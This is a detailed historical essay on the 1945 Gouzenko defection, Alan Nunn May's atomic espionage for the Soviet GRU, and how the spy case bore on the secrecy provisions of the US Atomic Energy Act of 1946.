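# The Gouzenko Spy Case and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946

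## Atomic secrecy and the proposals for sharing in late 1945

Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected in September 1945 with papers showing that Soviet military intelligence, the GRU, ran a network of agents in Canada. The network had obtained atomic information, chiefly from a British physicist, Alan Nunn May. When the case became public in February 1946, a US Senate committee under Brien McMahon of Connecticut was already working on the law that would govern atomic energy in the United States. The bill McMahon had introduced on 20 December 1945 contained a section headed "Dissemination of Information". In the Atomic Energy Act that President Harry Truman signed on 1 August 1946, the corresponding section was headed "Control of Information", and some disclosures of atomic secrets could carry the death penalty.

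Historians disagree about how much the spy scandal helped turn a fairly open atomic bill into a secretive law. In *Liminal 1946*, Alex Wellerstein (2013) gives it a large role, writing that news of the spy ring dashed "the anti-secrecy lobby onto the rocks". Richard Hewlett, then chief historian of the US Department of Energy, gave it a smaller one in a study that the U.S. Congress printed in 1980. In his account, the senators already cared more about guarding "the secret" than about scientific freedom, and the spy news strengthened this preference. Choosing between these views depends partly on how open American policy was before the scandal broke, and on what people in 1945 proposed to open, and to whom.

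### The wartime project and its allies

The Manhattan Project was the wartime US programme, with British and Canadian participation, that built the first atomic bombs. The Army ran it under General Leslie Groves, whose chief precaution was compartmentalization, which limited each worker to the information his own task required. According to Relyea's *Information, Secrecy, and Atomic Energy* (1980–81), by August 1945 the project had reportedly investigated some 400,000 employees and cleared about 600 firms. Its security staff had also looked into more than 1,500 cases of information reaching unauthorised people and roughly 100 cases of suspected espionage. Project officials had therefore long been worried about spying when Gouzenko defected, though the public had heard nothing of it.

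Britain had given the work much of its early impetus. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily. A British committee code-named MAUD concluded in 1941 that such a bomb was feasible, and its findings helped persuade American officials to speed up their own research. The United States was soon spending far more than Britain, and in early 1943 American officials sharply reduced the information they shared with the British. After the two governments resumed cooperation, about two dozen scientists from the British mission worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, and others worked on uranium separation in California.

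Canada supplied uranium from a mine at Great Bear Lake and refined it in Ontario. It also hosted a joint laboratory in Montreal, where British, Canadian and exiled European scientists designed a reactor that used heavy water to slow its neutrons. Nunn May worked there. Groves, as Wellerstein notes, had kept the Canadian side away from whatever he considered really important, so a spy in Montreal could learn far less than one at Los Alamos.

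Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill restored atomic cooperation between their governments with the Quebec Agreement, which they signed in secret on 19 August 1943. Each government promised never to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass information about it to third parties without the other's consent. Churchill also gave up any claim to postwar industrial benefits beyond what the president judged fair. A Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with American, British and Canadian members, would oversee the joint work.

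The Quebec Agreement provided for full interchange of information between scientists of the two countries working in the same part of the field, but exchange on the design and operation of large plants required special arrangements approved by the committee. Britain thus had a strong claim to scientific results but a weaker one to the industrial methods it would need for a programme of its own. The agreement also had no clear provision for exchange in peacetime. Roosevelt and Churchill added one in September 1944, in an equally secret note from Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, which extended full collaboration beyond the defeat of Japan until both governments agreed to end it.

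### What the government published in August 1945

In his statement of 6 August 1945, the day of the Hiroshima bombing, Truman said that the government would normally make everything about the atomic work public. For the present, it would withhold "the technical processes of production or all the military applications" while officials considered how to protect the country and the world from sudden destruction.

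Within a week the government released the Smyth Report, a book-length account of the project that Groves had asked Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist, to write. The report was nearly withheld. On 2 August, American officials and British representatives argued over its release, and some of the British strongly opposed it. British assent mattered because of the Quebec Agreement's rule on third parties. According to Wellerstein, in *Documents from Restricted Data*, Truman settled the dispute only after both bombs had fallen.

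The Smyth Report revealed that a chain reaction in uranium worked, that American plants had separated uranium-235 by more than one method, and that reactors in Washington State had made plutonium, a second bomb material. Smyth explained the physics and outlined the plants, but left out industrial details a builder would want, such as the composition of the porous barriers in the gaseous diffusion plant. He also withheld production figures, the amount of material in a bomb, and implosion, the use of explosives to compress plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb. Hewlett writes that every technical specification of the processes remained classified, as did some fundamental physical properties of the heavy elements.

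A history of official secrecy hosted by the Federation of American Scientists attributes to Smyth the view that unclassified sources already held most of the information on the bomb's development. That is a fair description of the underlying physics, much of which had appeared in journals before the war, but a poor one of the engineering, on which the United States had spent most of its money. The distinction matters for what followed because people who disagreed about whether there was a secret to keep were often talking about different kinds of knowledge.

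Groves also used the report to show his staff what they could discuss, and he warned in the foreword that anyone disclosing more risked prosecution under the Espionage Act, the 1917 law against passing on defence information. Although he did not favour open publication, he was preparing for a good deal of wartime research to come out. In the autumn, with legislation delayed, he asked J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, to devise a system for releasing more. This led to a committee of senior scientists under the physicist Richard Tolman, whose November report became the foundation of later declassification policy. The committee treated some disclosures as more dangerous than others and provided for the release of documents, which wartime practice had almost entirely banned.

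### Moscow, London and the American laboratories

In the autumn of 1945, the phrase "sharing the secret" covered three proposals: offering information to the Soviet Union, continuing the wartime exchange with Britain and Canada, and allowing American scientists to publish freely. People argued about these as though they were one proposal, but a politician could consistently support any one of them and oppose the others.

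The loudest argument was about Moscow. In September Henry Stimson, about to retire as Secretary of War, proposed approaching the Soviet government directly about controlling the bomb. The cabinet split over this on 21 September, and newspapers soon reported that Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, wanted to give the Russians the bomb. Wallace had supported only an exchange of scientific information. Truman told Congress on 3 October that the essential theory was already widely known and that he would open talks on international control, beginning with Britain and Canada. A few days later he told reporters that the United States would not give away its engineering know-how, a position that opinion polls suggest most Americans shared.

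The United States already exchanged atomic information with Britain and Canada, under promises that two heads of government had signed, and the issue was whether the exchange would continue. There was little public debate about this because neither the public nor the senators drafting the law knew of the Quebec Agreement.

American physicists wanted to return to ordinary scientific life. A chemist's wish to publish a measurement on uranium was separate from any proposal to share atomic information with the Soviet government, but the two issues overlapped in practice. Soviet physicists could read American journals, so any freedom to publish was also a form of sharing with the Soviet Union. A statute strict enough to keep information from the Soviet Union would also keep it from Britain, unless it included an exception.

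On 28 November, Groves urged Congress to keep domestic and international policy apart, testifying in the hearings of the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) that the country needed domestic control whatever international arrangement it might eventually reach. He wanted Congress to act quickly because the project was losing key people every day, as nobody could tell them what its future would be. He was right that somebody had to run the plants, but many scientists thought a harsh domestic law would make an international agreement harder to get, because it would signal to other governments that Washington regarded atomic energy mainly as a weapon.

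Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, met in Washington and issued the fullest official statement on sharing, a joint declaration dated 15 November 1945. They offered to exchange fundamental scientific information and scientists with any country that would do the same. They would share detailed information on industrial applications with other members of the United Nations only once there were "effective enforceable safeguards" against its use for destructive purposes. They set this condition because making fuel for power and making explosive for bombs depend largely on the same methods.

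The declaration also called for a United Nations commission to draw up proposals for exchanging basic science, confining atomic energy to peaceful uses, removing atomic weapons from national armaments, and using inspection and other safeguards to protect states that complied. Under this plan for international control, a United Nations body would supervise dangerous atomic work so that safety did not depend on each country's secrecy. The plan did not commit anyone to hand over a production method in 1945 or on any fixed date afterwards. The three leaders had expressly declined to make the immediate giveaway that critics feared.

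The leaders dealt with exchange among their own three countries separately and in private. On 16 November they signed a short memorandum expressing a desire for "full and effective cooperation." By then all three men knew of Gouzenko's revelations, which their governments were keeping quiet. They had offered Moscow a conditional bargain even though they knew of Soviet spying, and that knowledge may well have made the condition look wiser.

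Congress was more suspicious. When Secretary of State James Byrnes went to Moscow in December with the plan for a United Nations commission, Senator Arthur Vandenberg and other members of McMahon's committee complained to Truman that Byrnes might disclose information before any safeguards existed. They complained two months before the spy case became public, which lends some support to Hewlett's view of the senators, at least about Moscow.

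### The May-Johnson bill

The first bill before Congress came from the War Department. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, General Kenneth Royall and a private lawyer, William Marbury, worked on it with the Interim Committee, a panel that advised Truman on the bomb. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it in October 1945 with Truman's support. It would have set up a part-time commission with a powerful full-time administrator and deputy, both of whom could have been military officers. The commission would have had custody of raw materials, plants, patents and technical information.

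The May-Johnson bill gave the commission wide authority to write its own security rules. According to the National WWII Museum, the bill set a penalty of up to $100,000 in fines or up to five years in prison for sharing atomic information. The bill encouraged research in general terms, but scientists from Chicago and Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, pointed out that it offered no means of enforcing this. They also wrote that the commission would be "virtually immune from outside criticism or review" because its own rules could hide the decisions a critic would need to see.

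May held a single day of hearings, on 9 October, with Groves among the witnesses. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped start the American uranium work, and other project scientists went to Washington to protest and won a second day, on 18 October. By then much of the profession openly opposed the bill. TIME's *The Guilty Men* reported at the time that some scientists were talking of breaking the Army's security regulations to force a showdown. Vannevar Bush, the head of wartime research, supported the bill, however, and Oppenheimer at first saw no pressing problem with it. The protests led the House committee to begin overhauling the bill, which never reached a vote of the full House. Truman withdrew his support before the end of the year.

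### The McMahon bill as introduced

McMahon, a first-term senator, had meanwhile won the chair of the new Senate committee. He took on Edward Condon, a physicist, as scientific adviser and James Newman, a lawyer who had fought the May-Johnson bill from inside the administration, as special assistant. Newman did much of the drafting. Wellerstein describes the resulting bill as looking like something the scientists would have written.

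Its statement of purpose called for "free dissemination of basic scientific information" and for "maximum liberality" in releasing related technical information. Section 9, "Dissemination of Information", set out the rules, beginning with "Basic scientific information in the fields specified in section 3 may be freely disseminated." Basic information included theoretical knowledge in physics, chemistry, biology and therapy, and "all results capable of accomplishment". It excluded "the processes or techniques of accomplishing them", which counted as related technical information. A scientist could therefore have announced that a certain separation of uranium was possible, but would not have been free to publish the method.

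Accounts of the bill differ on whether it had any secrecy rule. *United States Atomic Energy Commission formed*, a short history from the Y-12 National Security Complex, a weapons plant in Tennessee, quotes the sentence on basic science and concludes that the intent was to share scientific information freely. That is correct about basic science but leaves out the bill's treatment of technical information. Hewlett, working from the text in the Senate hearings, reports that the new Atomic Energy Commission could restrict technical information in the interest of national security "within the meaning of the Espionage Act". An archived copy of Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* also quotes a phrase from section 9 that made release "with the utmost liberality" subject to the president's foreign and domestic policies.

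The original McMahon bill provided for secrets, but it did not create a special legal class of atomic information that was secret by default. Secrecy would have been the exception, and it would have rested on a general statute under which prosecutors usually had to show that the accused meant to harm the United States or help a foreign power, or had reason to expect that result. Under the May-Johnson bill, the commission would have decided through its own regulations what people could say. Neither bill would have published the design of the bomb, but they differed widely in whether they presumed information to be secret and in their penalties.

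A senator could doubt the McMahon bill's distinction between basic and technical information without knowing about the Ottawa spy case. Quist observes in *Security Classification of Information* that this line is hard to draw, and his history of wartime science includes an example. In 1940 American physicists voluntarily withheld a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, which implied that graphite, a form of carbon, would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Such a measurement would ordinarily count as basic physics, and on a natural reading section 9 would have let anyone publish it. Yet withholding it may have delayed the German programme by years.

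The bill was strict about materials. It banned private ownership of fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and of the facilities that used it. It also assigned the related patents to the commission, with compensation for inventors. Pairing these controls with free science made sense because nobody can make a bomb from theory alone, so a government that controlled the uranium and the plants could restrict the physics less. Inspectors could apply the same principle internationally, since factories and ore are easier to track than ideas.

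Scientists backed McMahon's version for several reasons, some of which had little to do with publishing. They wanted civilians in charge, and many had resented Groves's compartmentalization throughout the war. They also thought controls on basic research would harm the country that imposed them. Enrico Fermi, who had built the first reactor, warned that without free research the United States would "lose its superiority in scientific pursuit". Others were concerned about an arms race. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had argued in a 1944 memorandum that continued secrecy was a fallacy and that openness was the way to avoid such a race. He failed to persuade Roosevelt or Churchill but had more success with his colleagues at Los Alamos.

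These scientists did not oppose all secrecy on principle. Physicists in America had begun withholding papers on fission before the Army became involved, and the civilian scientists who ran early war research had adopted compartmentalization to show the armed services that they could be trusted. Most saw such measures as a response to Hitler. After Germany's defeat, they thought the case for these measures was weaker, and they expected other countries to work out the physics themselves before long.

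The project's scientists also formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, later the Federation of American Scientists, with a small Washington office and one secretary. The League of Women Voters and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of trade unions, were among the groups that joined the campaign for civilian control. This broad support helped the campaign but hid differences in priorities. A voter could want civilians to run atomic energy and still want them to guard its secrets closely, so the scientists' success against the Army's bill is weak evidence that the public shared their views on publication.

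Groves opposed the new bill. According to the Atomic Archive's *The McMahon Bill*, he objected to its weak security provisions, the military's small role, civilian custody of the weapons and the requirement that commissioners serve full-time. He had raised his complaint about security before the spy scandal became public, and he could press it when hearings on the bill opened in January 1946.

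## Gouzenko's documents and what Alan Nunn May gave the Soviet Union

When Senate hearings on the McMahon bill opened in January 1946, the Canadian, British and American governments had known about the Ottawa spy ring for four months. They had learned nearly all of this from Gouzenko and the papers he had taken from the Soviet embassy. The fullest account from the time is the report of the Royal Commission (1946), a Canadian inquiry led by two Supreme Court judges, Robert Taschereau and R. L. Kellock. They heard 116 witnesses and reported on 27 June 1946, while the McMahon bill was still before Congress.

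### The defection

Gouzenko, a lieutenant trained in ciphers, came to Ottawa in June 1943 with Colonel Nikolai Zabotin, the Soviet military attaché. Zabotin officially dealt with the Canadian forces and secretly ran the GRU's agents in Canada. Gouzenko enciphered Zabotin's messages to Moscow and deciphered the replies. He worked behind a double steel door, in a wing whose windows had iron bars and steel shutters. Five clerks worked there, each serving a different branch of the Soviet mission and using a cipher the others did not know. Gouzenko therefore handled the GRU's messages but not those of the NKVD, the Soviet political police, which had its own network in Canada.

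Moscow first recalled Gouzenko in September 1944, but Zabotin persuaded his superiors to let him stay. A definite order to return came in August 1945. Gouzenko told the commissioners that he had turned against his government because he had seen free elections, full shops, and Canadians collecting money for Russia while the embassy spied on them. During his last weeks at work he chose the documents he wanted and folded over their corners so that he could find them quickly in the files. He walked out with them at about eight in the evening on 5 September.

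Most accounts say Gouzenko took 109 documents, though *The Viennese Connection* (Brown, 2009), a study based on the files of the British security service MI5, gives a round figure of 100 and says he carried them inside his shirt. They included telegrams to and from Moscow, handwritten notes, and dossiers on individual agents. Some accounts add Soviet code books, but that seems doubtful because, according to the Royal Commission, the cipher books went into a sealed bag every night, which another official kept.

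Gouzenko wanted a newspaper to publish his story, so he went to the *Ottawa Journal*. The night editor would not take responsibility for it and sent him to the Department of Justice, which had closed for the day. On 6 September he returned to the department with his wife and small son and waited for hours, but the minister did not see him. He tried the newspaper again, and a reporter suggested that he apply for Canadian citizenship. Officials had meanwhile told Prime Minister Mackenzie King about Gouzenko, and King wrote that the news was "like a bomb on top of everything else". He at first wanted to keep out of the matter because the Soviet Union was still formally a friend.

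That evening one of Zabotin's drivers knocked at the Gouzenkos' flat and called Gouzenko's name. Gouzenko kept quiet, but his son ran across the room and gave them away. Gouzenko went out to the back balcony and asked a neighbour, an air force non-commissioned officer, to look after the boy if anything happened to his parents. Another neighbour took the family in for the night, and the airman cycled off to find the police. Two constables agreed to watch the building and to come if the light in the second neighbour's bathroom went out.

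Shortly before midnight, four men from the embassy broke into the empty flat. They were led by Vitali Pavlov, who was officially a second secretary but in fact headed the NKVD in Canada. Among them was Lieutenant Pavel Angelov, the officer who had been meeting Nunn May. When the constables found them searching the closets, Pavlov claimed that they had the owner's permission but had lost the key. Constable Walsh picked up part of the broken lock and said it did not look as if it had been opened with a key. The men left while a police inspector was away making inquiries.

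On the morning of 7 September, Gouzenko gave his papers to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and asked for protective custody. The police later hid him and his family at Camp X, a secret wartime training site. Also on 7 September, the Soviet embassy wrote to the Canadian government, accusing him of stealing money and asking for his deportation "as a capital criminal". A second note a week later asked Canada to hand him over without trial. The commissioners dismissed the theft charge as an afterthought and took the break-in and the two notes as evidence that the papers were genuine.

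They had other evidence too. Zabotin and two of his officers had signed the guest book at a Canadian's hunting lodge, and an expert matched their handwriting to that in the documents. An Ottawa dealer had sold the embassy the same coloured paper. One officer noted that an agent had arrived in a torrential downpour on 25 August, and weather records showed the heaviest rain of the month that evening. On 20 February 1946 the Soviet government admitted that members of the attaché's staff had received secret information, though it called the information insignificant. This evidence leaves little reason to doubt the documents themselves, but how much harm they reveal is harder to establish.

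### Zabotin's network

Zabotin, whose cover name was Grant, recruited mainly through the Canadian Communist Party. His two chief helpers were Sam Carr, the party's national organiser, and Fred Rose, who in 1943 became the only Communist in the House of Commons. Both knew the Marxist study groups that met in private homes in Ottawa, Montreal and Toronto, and several agents had attended one. Few of the agents spied for money. The commissioners thought secret party membership had accustomed them to concealment and divided loyalty well before anyone asked them for a document.

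Gordon Lunan, an officer who edited a magazine for Canadian troops overseas, managed a group of three. The most productive was Durnford Smith, an engineer at the National Research Council, the government's scientific agency. He supplied 17 reports on radar, about 700 pages, between March and August 1945. Edward Mazerall, another engineer there, gave Lunan two confidential papers, one of which was due to be presented at a London conference that Soviet delegates would attend. Israel Halperin, a mathematician serving in the artillery, talked about explosives plants but refused to put anything in writing, and eventually broke off contact.

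Other agents reported directly or through Rose. Raymond Boyer, a chemist at McGill University in Montreal, passed on information about RDX, a powerful explosive whose details the United States had refused to share with Moscow. Kathleen Willsher worked in the office of the British High Commissioner and Emma Woikin in the cipher division of Canada's foreign ministry, and both gave the network political secrets. A group of civil servants supplied figures on production, transport and finance. The embassy also sought Canadian passports and birth certificates, which Moscow could use to plant agents under false names.

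Most of this material had nothing to do with atomic energy. The Royal Commission ranked radar second only to the bomb among the secrets involved, and reported that some authorities put anti-submarine detection higher still. The commissioners thought it prudent to assume that the Soviet Union now had everything Canada knew about detecting submarines. Smith, Boyer and the others had done real damage to the three allies' defences. Newspapers soon called the whole ring "atom spies", but the phrase fitted only one of its members.

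The network's other attempts to learn about the atomic project show how little its officers knew. In the spring of 1945 Zabotin's deputy, Lieutenant-Colonel Motinov, drafted a telegram about a new uranium plant from a conversation between Rose and Boyer. He placed the plant at Grand'Mère, Quebec, but it was being built at Chalk River, Ontario. Lunan asked Halperin to obtain some uranium-235, and Halperin told him it was absolutely impossible. When Smith offered to move into uranium research, Motinov recommended that he stay where he was.

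Zabotin was careful to ask the Canadian army only for harmless things, such as training pamphlets, lists of badges and tours of military camps, and the army refused him nothing. Colonel Jenkins, who handled the requests, told the commissioners that as far as the spying was concerned "we were absolute fools".

Accounts differ on how many people the authorities arrested and convicted. The figures are often given as 21 arrests and 11 convictions, but sometimes as 39 and 18. The lower arrest figure is closer to the commission's report, which has separate chapters on 19 people as agents, including Nunn May, and discusses three more in a chapter on a false passport, for a total of 22. Any total also depends on whether it includes Nunn May, whom a British court convicted, and on how it treats a verdict that a higher court overturned.

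The commissioners found guilt more readily than the courts did. They held, for example, that the Official Secrets Act required J. S. Benning, a civil servant, to show that he had not passed on information, and they reported against him because he had not satisfied them. They devoted another chapter to Agatha Chapman, a government economist who held study groups in her flat. A judge later dismissed the charge against her, saying that the prosecution had not established a case. The number of people named in the report is therefore a poor measure of the number of spies.

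### Nunn May's access to atomic work

Alan Nunn May was a nuclear physicist from Birmingham who had taken his doctorate at Cambridge under James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron. He joined the British atomic project in the spring of 1942 and moved to its Canadian branch, the Montreal laboratory, in January 1943. He became a senior member of the nuclear physics division and sat on two committees whose members saw secret reports. Colleagues also consulted him on physics problems throughout the laboratory's heavy-water reactor work.

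He also worked in the United States, at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which designed the reactors that made plutonium for the Manhattan Project. Its Argonne site had two experimental reactors, one using graphite and a small one using heavy water. According to dates that Groves gave a senator in March 1946, Nunn May was in Chicago on 8 January 1944, for two weeks in April, for a few days around the end of August, and from 25 September to 30 October. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by the staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the American programme for Congress, puts the number of visits at three. Groves also called the last visit the third, but his dates show four, and Brown found four in the British and American files.

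The autumn visit was the most important. Nunn May spent it on joint experiments with American scientists, and he probably heard about trouble at the first large reactor at Hanford, in Washington State. The reactor had started up in late September but soon shut down on its own because xenon-135, a gas that fission produces, was absorbing too many neutrons. By October Nunn May had spent more time at Argonne than any other British physicist. Groves did not suspect him but disliked anyone having such broad knowledge of the work, and in the spring of 1945 he refused him another visit.

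Nunn May later gave an MI5 interrogator another reason for his wide view. He said that his British superiors had told him to keep his eyes open in Chicago and report anything interesting, but not in writing, for fear of embarrassment if the Americans found out. Brown regards what he said in that interview as unreliable, but the story is plausible. Chadwick, who led the British scientists in America, wrote to a colleague at Los Alamos in September 1945 that they could not "go home with empty hands". The British government, however, thought it had helped to create the knowledge its scientists were bringing back, a claim the Soviet government could not make about what Nunn May gave it.

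Nunn May had first approached Soviet intelligence in Britain. The Independent's *Alan Nunn May* (2003), an obituary by Brian Cathcart, describes a statement he dictated to a relative shortly before he died in January 2003. In it, he said he had read a secret American report warning that Germany might scatter radioactive poison over a wide area, and had passed on the warning because he thought the Russians were in greater danger than the West. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alan Nunn May* places this in 1940. Brown's date of 1942 is more likely, since Nunn May was not yet working on atomic energy in 1940.

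Soviet officers then told Nunn May to set up a radio station in Canada, which he thought dangerous and did not do. Accounts of when the GRU approached him again range from the end of 1944 to May 1945. The later date is probably wrong, because one of Gouzenko's documents, from about April 1945, is an instruction to Angelov to ask Nunn May for a sample of uranium-235 and the location of the American bomb plant. Angelov called at Nunn May's flat in Montreal, and they met several times after that.

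### What he handed over

The best direct evidence of what Nunn May told Angelov is a telegram that Zabotin sent to Moscow on 9 August 1945, three days after Hiroshima. Zabotin reported that the bomb tested in New Mexico used "49", the project's code for plutonium-239, and that the bomb dropped on Japan used uranium-235. He also reported that a plant at Clinton (Oak Ridge) was producing 400 grams of uranium-235 a day by magnetic separation. He wrote that plutonium output was probably twice that, from graphite reactors each planned to run at 250 megawatts and make 250 grams a day.

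These figures are consistent. A reactor of this type makes roughly one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat, so 250 megawatts would give about 250 grams a day. Hanford had three such reactors, which together would make 750 grams a day, close to double the figure for uranium. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. Anyone who knew that weight could have worked out that Hanford, running as planned, could supply enough plutonium for a new bomb about every eight days.

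Nunn May almost certainly did not know the weight, which was a Los Alamos secret. He may have partly inferred the output figures, since he had never visited Hanford and Groves thought he knew only enough to guess at production rates. The figures were still useful, because the Smyth Report, published a few days after the telegram, withheld such information. The Smyth Report therefore did not make all of Nunn May's report redundant, although the Soviet government later implied that it did.

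Nunn May also gave Angelov two specimens of uranium. Uranium-235 makes up only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. The two isotopes (forms of an element whose atoms differ only in weight) are almost identical chemically, so separating them takes enormous plants. "Enriched" uranium contains more than the natural share of uranium-235.

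Uranium-233 barely exists in nature. It forms when thorium, a metal more plentiful than uranium, absorbs a neutron in a reactor and decays, first into protactinium and then, after some weeks, into uranium-233. Like uranium-235 and plutonium-239, it can sustain a chain reaction, so it offered a country with plenty of thorium a possible route to reactor fuel or bombs. John Cockcroft, the head of the Montreal laboratory, noted in September 1945 that Nunn May had studied the isotope's properties in Chicago and would understand why it might matter in future.

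Both specimens were tiny. Zabotin reported 162 micrograms of uranium-233 oxide in a thin layer on platinum, but Nunn May estimated about 100 micrograms in his confession. Nunn May also said he had given Angelov about a milligram of slightly enriched uranium-235 oxide in a small glass tube. Zabotin's telegram does not mention this second specimen. It is uncertain where Nunn May got the specimens. The Royal Commission suggested Montreal, but the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy thought Chicago more likely.

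A physicist can learn a good deal from a sample this small. By putting a thin film of uranium-233 in a beam of neutrons and counting the fragments that fly out, he can measure how readily its atoms split, which anyone designing a reactor or a bomb around the material would need to know. By counting the particles it gives off on its own, he can work out how fast it decays. Making even this much would have required a strong source of neutrons, and the Soviet Union did not have a working reactor until December 1946. Sir Wallace Akers, the industrial chemist who directed the British project, said at Nunn May's committal hearing that the specimens would let scientists determine important nuclear data sooner than if they had first had to prepare the material.

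The uranium-235 was less novel, because Soviet physicists could already study its fission in natural uranium. They could have used a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by weight, to measure how far the Americans had enriched the specimen, but not to learn how the separation plant worked, how to make the barriers in a diffusion plant, or how large the output was. The specimen was also far too small to make a weapon, since a uranium bomb of the Hiroshima type needed tens of kilograms, tens of millions of times the amount in the tube.

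Cockcroft was more worried that Nunn May might have had access to uranium from an American reactor containing perhaps a milligram of plutonium. He thought this "would be of great value in starting up chemical separation work". Chemists needed some plutonium to learn how it behaved before they could extract it from spent reactor fuel on a large scale. Nothing in Gouzenko's documents or Nunn May's confession shows that he took any.

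Motinov flew to Moscow with the specimens, so the GRU evidently valued them. It is hard to believe the story that he carried them under his waistband and suffered a wound that left him needing blood transfusions for life. Uranium-233 gives off mainly alpha particles, which a sheet of paper stops, and 162 micrograms emits only about 60,000 of them a second.

Nunn May's written material may have mattered more than the uranium. In 1946 he admitted giving Angelov one report on atomic research as he knew it. In his 2003 statement he said that he had also borrowed documents from the Montreal laboratory's library, many of them American, and lent them to his contact, who had them photographed in Ottawa and brought them back. The Montreal theorists alone wrote 80 secret reports, which, according to a later technical review, worked out most of the important parts of modern reactor theory from first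 principles. If he copied these, Brown argues, he gave Soviet engineers "a feast of new ideas and reliable theories", but nobody has established how many he copied.

He also passed on the little he knew about the proximity fuse, which was far from his own field. The fuse was a small radio set that made an anti-aircraft shell explode close to its target. Moscow wanted much more, and on 22 August the GRU's director ordered Zabotin to obtain documents on the bomb itself, including "the technical process, drawings, calculations". Nine days later Zabotin was still asking whether Nunn May's uranium material had satisfied the scientists, and the papers contain no answer.

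### Motives, confession and trial

Nunn May told the police that he had wanted to make sure that the development of atomic energy "was not confined to U.S.A." He said the decision had been painful and that he had made it only because he thought it would contribute to the safety of mankind, not for gain. When he left prison, he told the press that he had acted rightly, and in his deathbed statement he still maintained that the Russians ought to have been informed.

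There is no strong evidence that Nunn May spied for money. Zabotin reported paying him 500 dollars, and Nunn May said he took about 200 more, along with a bottle of whisky, against his will. The commissioners put the total at 700 dollars or more and two bottles. According to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, Soviet officers routinely pressed small sums on agents to compromise them. Nunn May's family said he burned the money.

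Nunn May's claim to have acted for science as a whole is weaker. He gave the information secretly to one government, which shared none of its own results in return. When Norman Veall, a more junior Communist at the Montreal laboratory, asked whether he should also hand over atomic information, Nunn May advised against it. According to Zabotin, he thought Veall held too low a position and knew too little. Nunn May would have had less reason to discourage him if he had simply believed that everyone should have the knowledge. But he was also helping a wartime ally whose cause he supported, as did millions of people in Britain and Canada for much of that time.

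The case against Nunn May was difficult to prove because Gouzenko's papers contained only a cover name, Alek, and details that pointed to him. Chadwick and the British ambassador in Washington wanted to detain him in Canada, but the security services preferred to let him fly home as planned, hoping he would lead them to agents in Britain. According to the telegrams, he was to meet a new contact near the British Museum on 7, 17 or 27 October. He would carry *The Times* under his left arm, the contact would hold a copy of *Picture Post* and ask the shortest way to the Strand, and Nunn May would pass on regards from "Mikel".

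The police watched for Nunn May, but he never came. British intelligence had sent its reports on the case to Kim Philby, who headed its section for countering Soviet espionage. Philby was a Soviet agent and passed the reports to Moscow. Cathcart writes in The Independent that Nunn May's deathbed statement confirms an old suspicion that somebody tipped him off, though Nunn May did not say who. The surveillance found no other agents and no evidence fit for a court, and Philby knew that the documents alone could not support a charge.

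Nunn May denied everything when an interrogator questioned him on 15 February 1946. On 20 February Commander Leonard Burt of Scotland Yard told him that the authorities knew about the appointment he had missed. Nunn May replied that he had decided to wash his hands of the whole business, and he signed a statement. He would not name Angelov. According to Brown, this confession was the only admissible evidence against him. If he had kept denying everything, the British government might not have been able to convict the only atomic spy in the case.

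The police arrested Nunn May on 4 March. He pleaded not guilty at the committal hearing that month, where Akers agreed under questioning that most of what scientists knew about atomic energy was already in print "qualitatively, but not quantitatively". Nunn May changed his plea to guilty at the Old Bailey on 1 May. The attorney general, Sir Hartley Shawcross, told the judge that Nunn May's information could have saved foreign scientists considerable research time. He also said that nobody was suggesting the Russians were enemies, and that the offence was giving secrets to any unauthorised person. Mr Justice Oliver rejected the defence's portrayal of Nunn May as a man of honour, spoke of his "crass conceit", and sentenced him to ten years. Nunn May left prison in December 1952.

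### The damage, and Klaus Fuchs

The Royal Commission took evidence from Cockcroft and concluded that no one in Canada could have revealed how to make an atomic bomb, because no one there knew how. It found that Nunn May was the only person in the case who had disclosed anything about atomic energy, and that what he was known to have given would be "of considerable help" to Soviet research. The commissioners could not tell how much more he had passed on. They considered the value of each secret less important than the fact that Canadians had agreed to work under foreign orders against their own country.

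Cockcroft's private estimate, written within days of the defection, was similar. It listed what Nunn May knew, including the complete design of the Canadian heavy-water reactor, which Cockcroft did not think was of major importance. Nunn May had no official knowledge of how the Hanford reactors worked, but he probably had a fair idea of their power, dimensions and main difficulties. An intelligent physicist could get much of that from the Smyth Report. But Cockcroft was describing what Nunn May could have given, and he did not know about the library documents.

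The congressional study of April 1951 was more severe. The staff of the committee McMahon then chaired compiled it after the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 and the arrest of Klaus Fuchs in 1950. The study ranked four people by the harm they had probably done: Fuchs first, then Bruno Pontecorvo, Nunn May and David Greenglass. It concluded that together the four had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months.

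That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The study was written without access to Soviet records and argued by analogy that if the Americans had known early in the war what the Soviet Union had learned by the end of 1945, their own project would probably have been 18 months further on. It gave no separate figure for Nunn May, but considered it prudent to assume that he had told the Russians nearly everything of importance he knew. It treated Pontecorvo, a physicist from the Montreal laboratory, in the same way. It ranked him second because he had fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, although there was no proof that he had passed on any secrets before then. Such assumptions make sense for officials deciding which secrets to regard as lost, but they do not show what a spy delivered.

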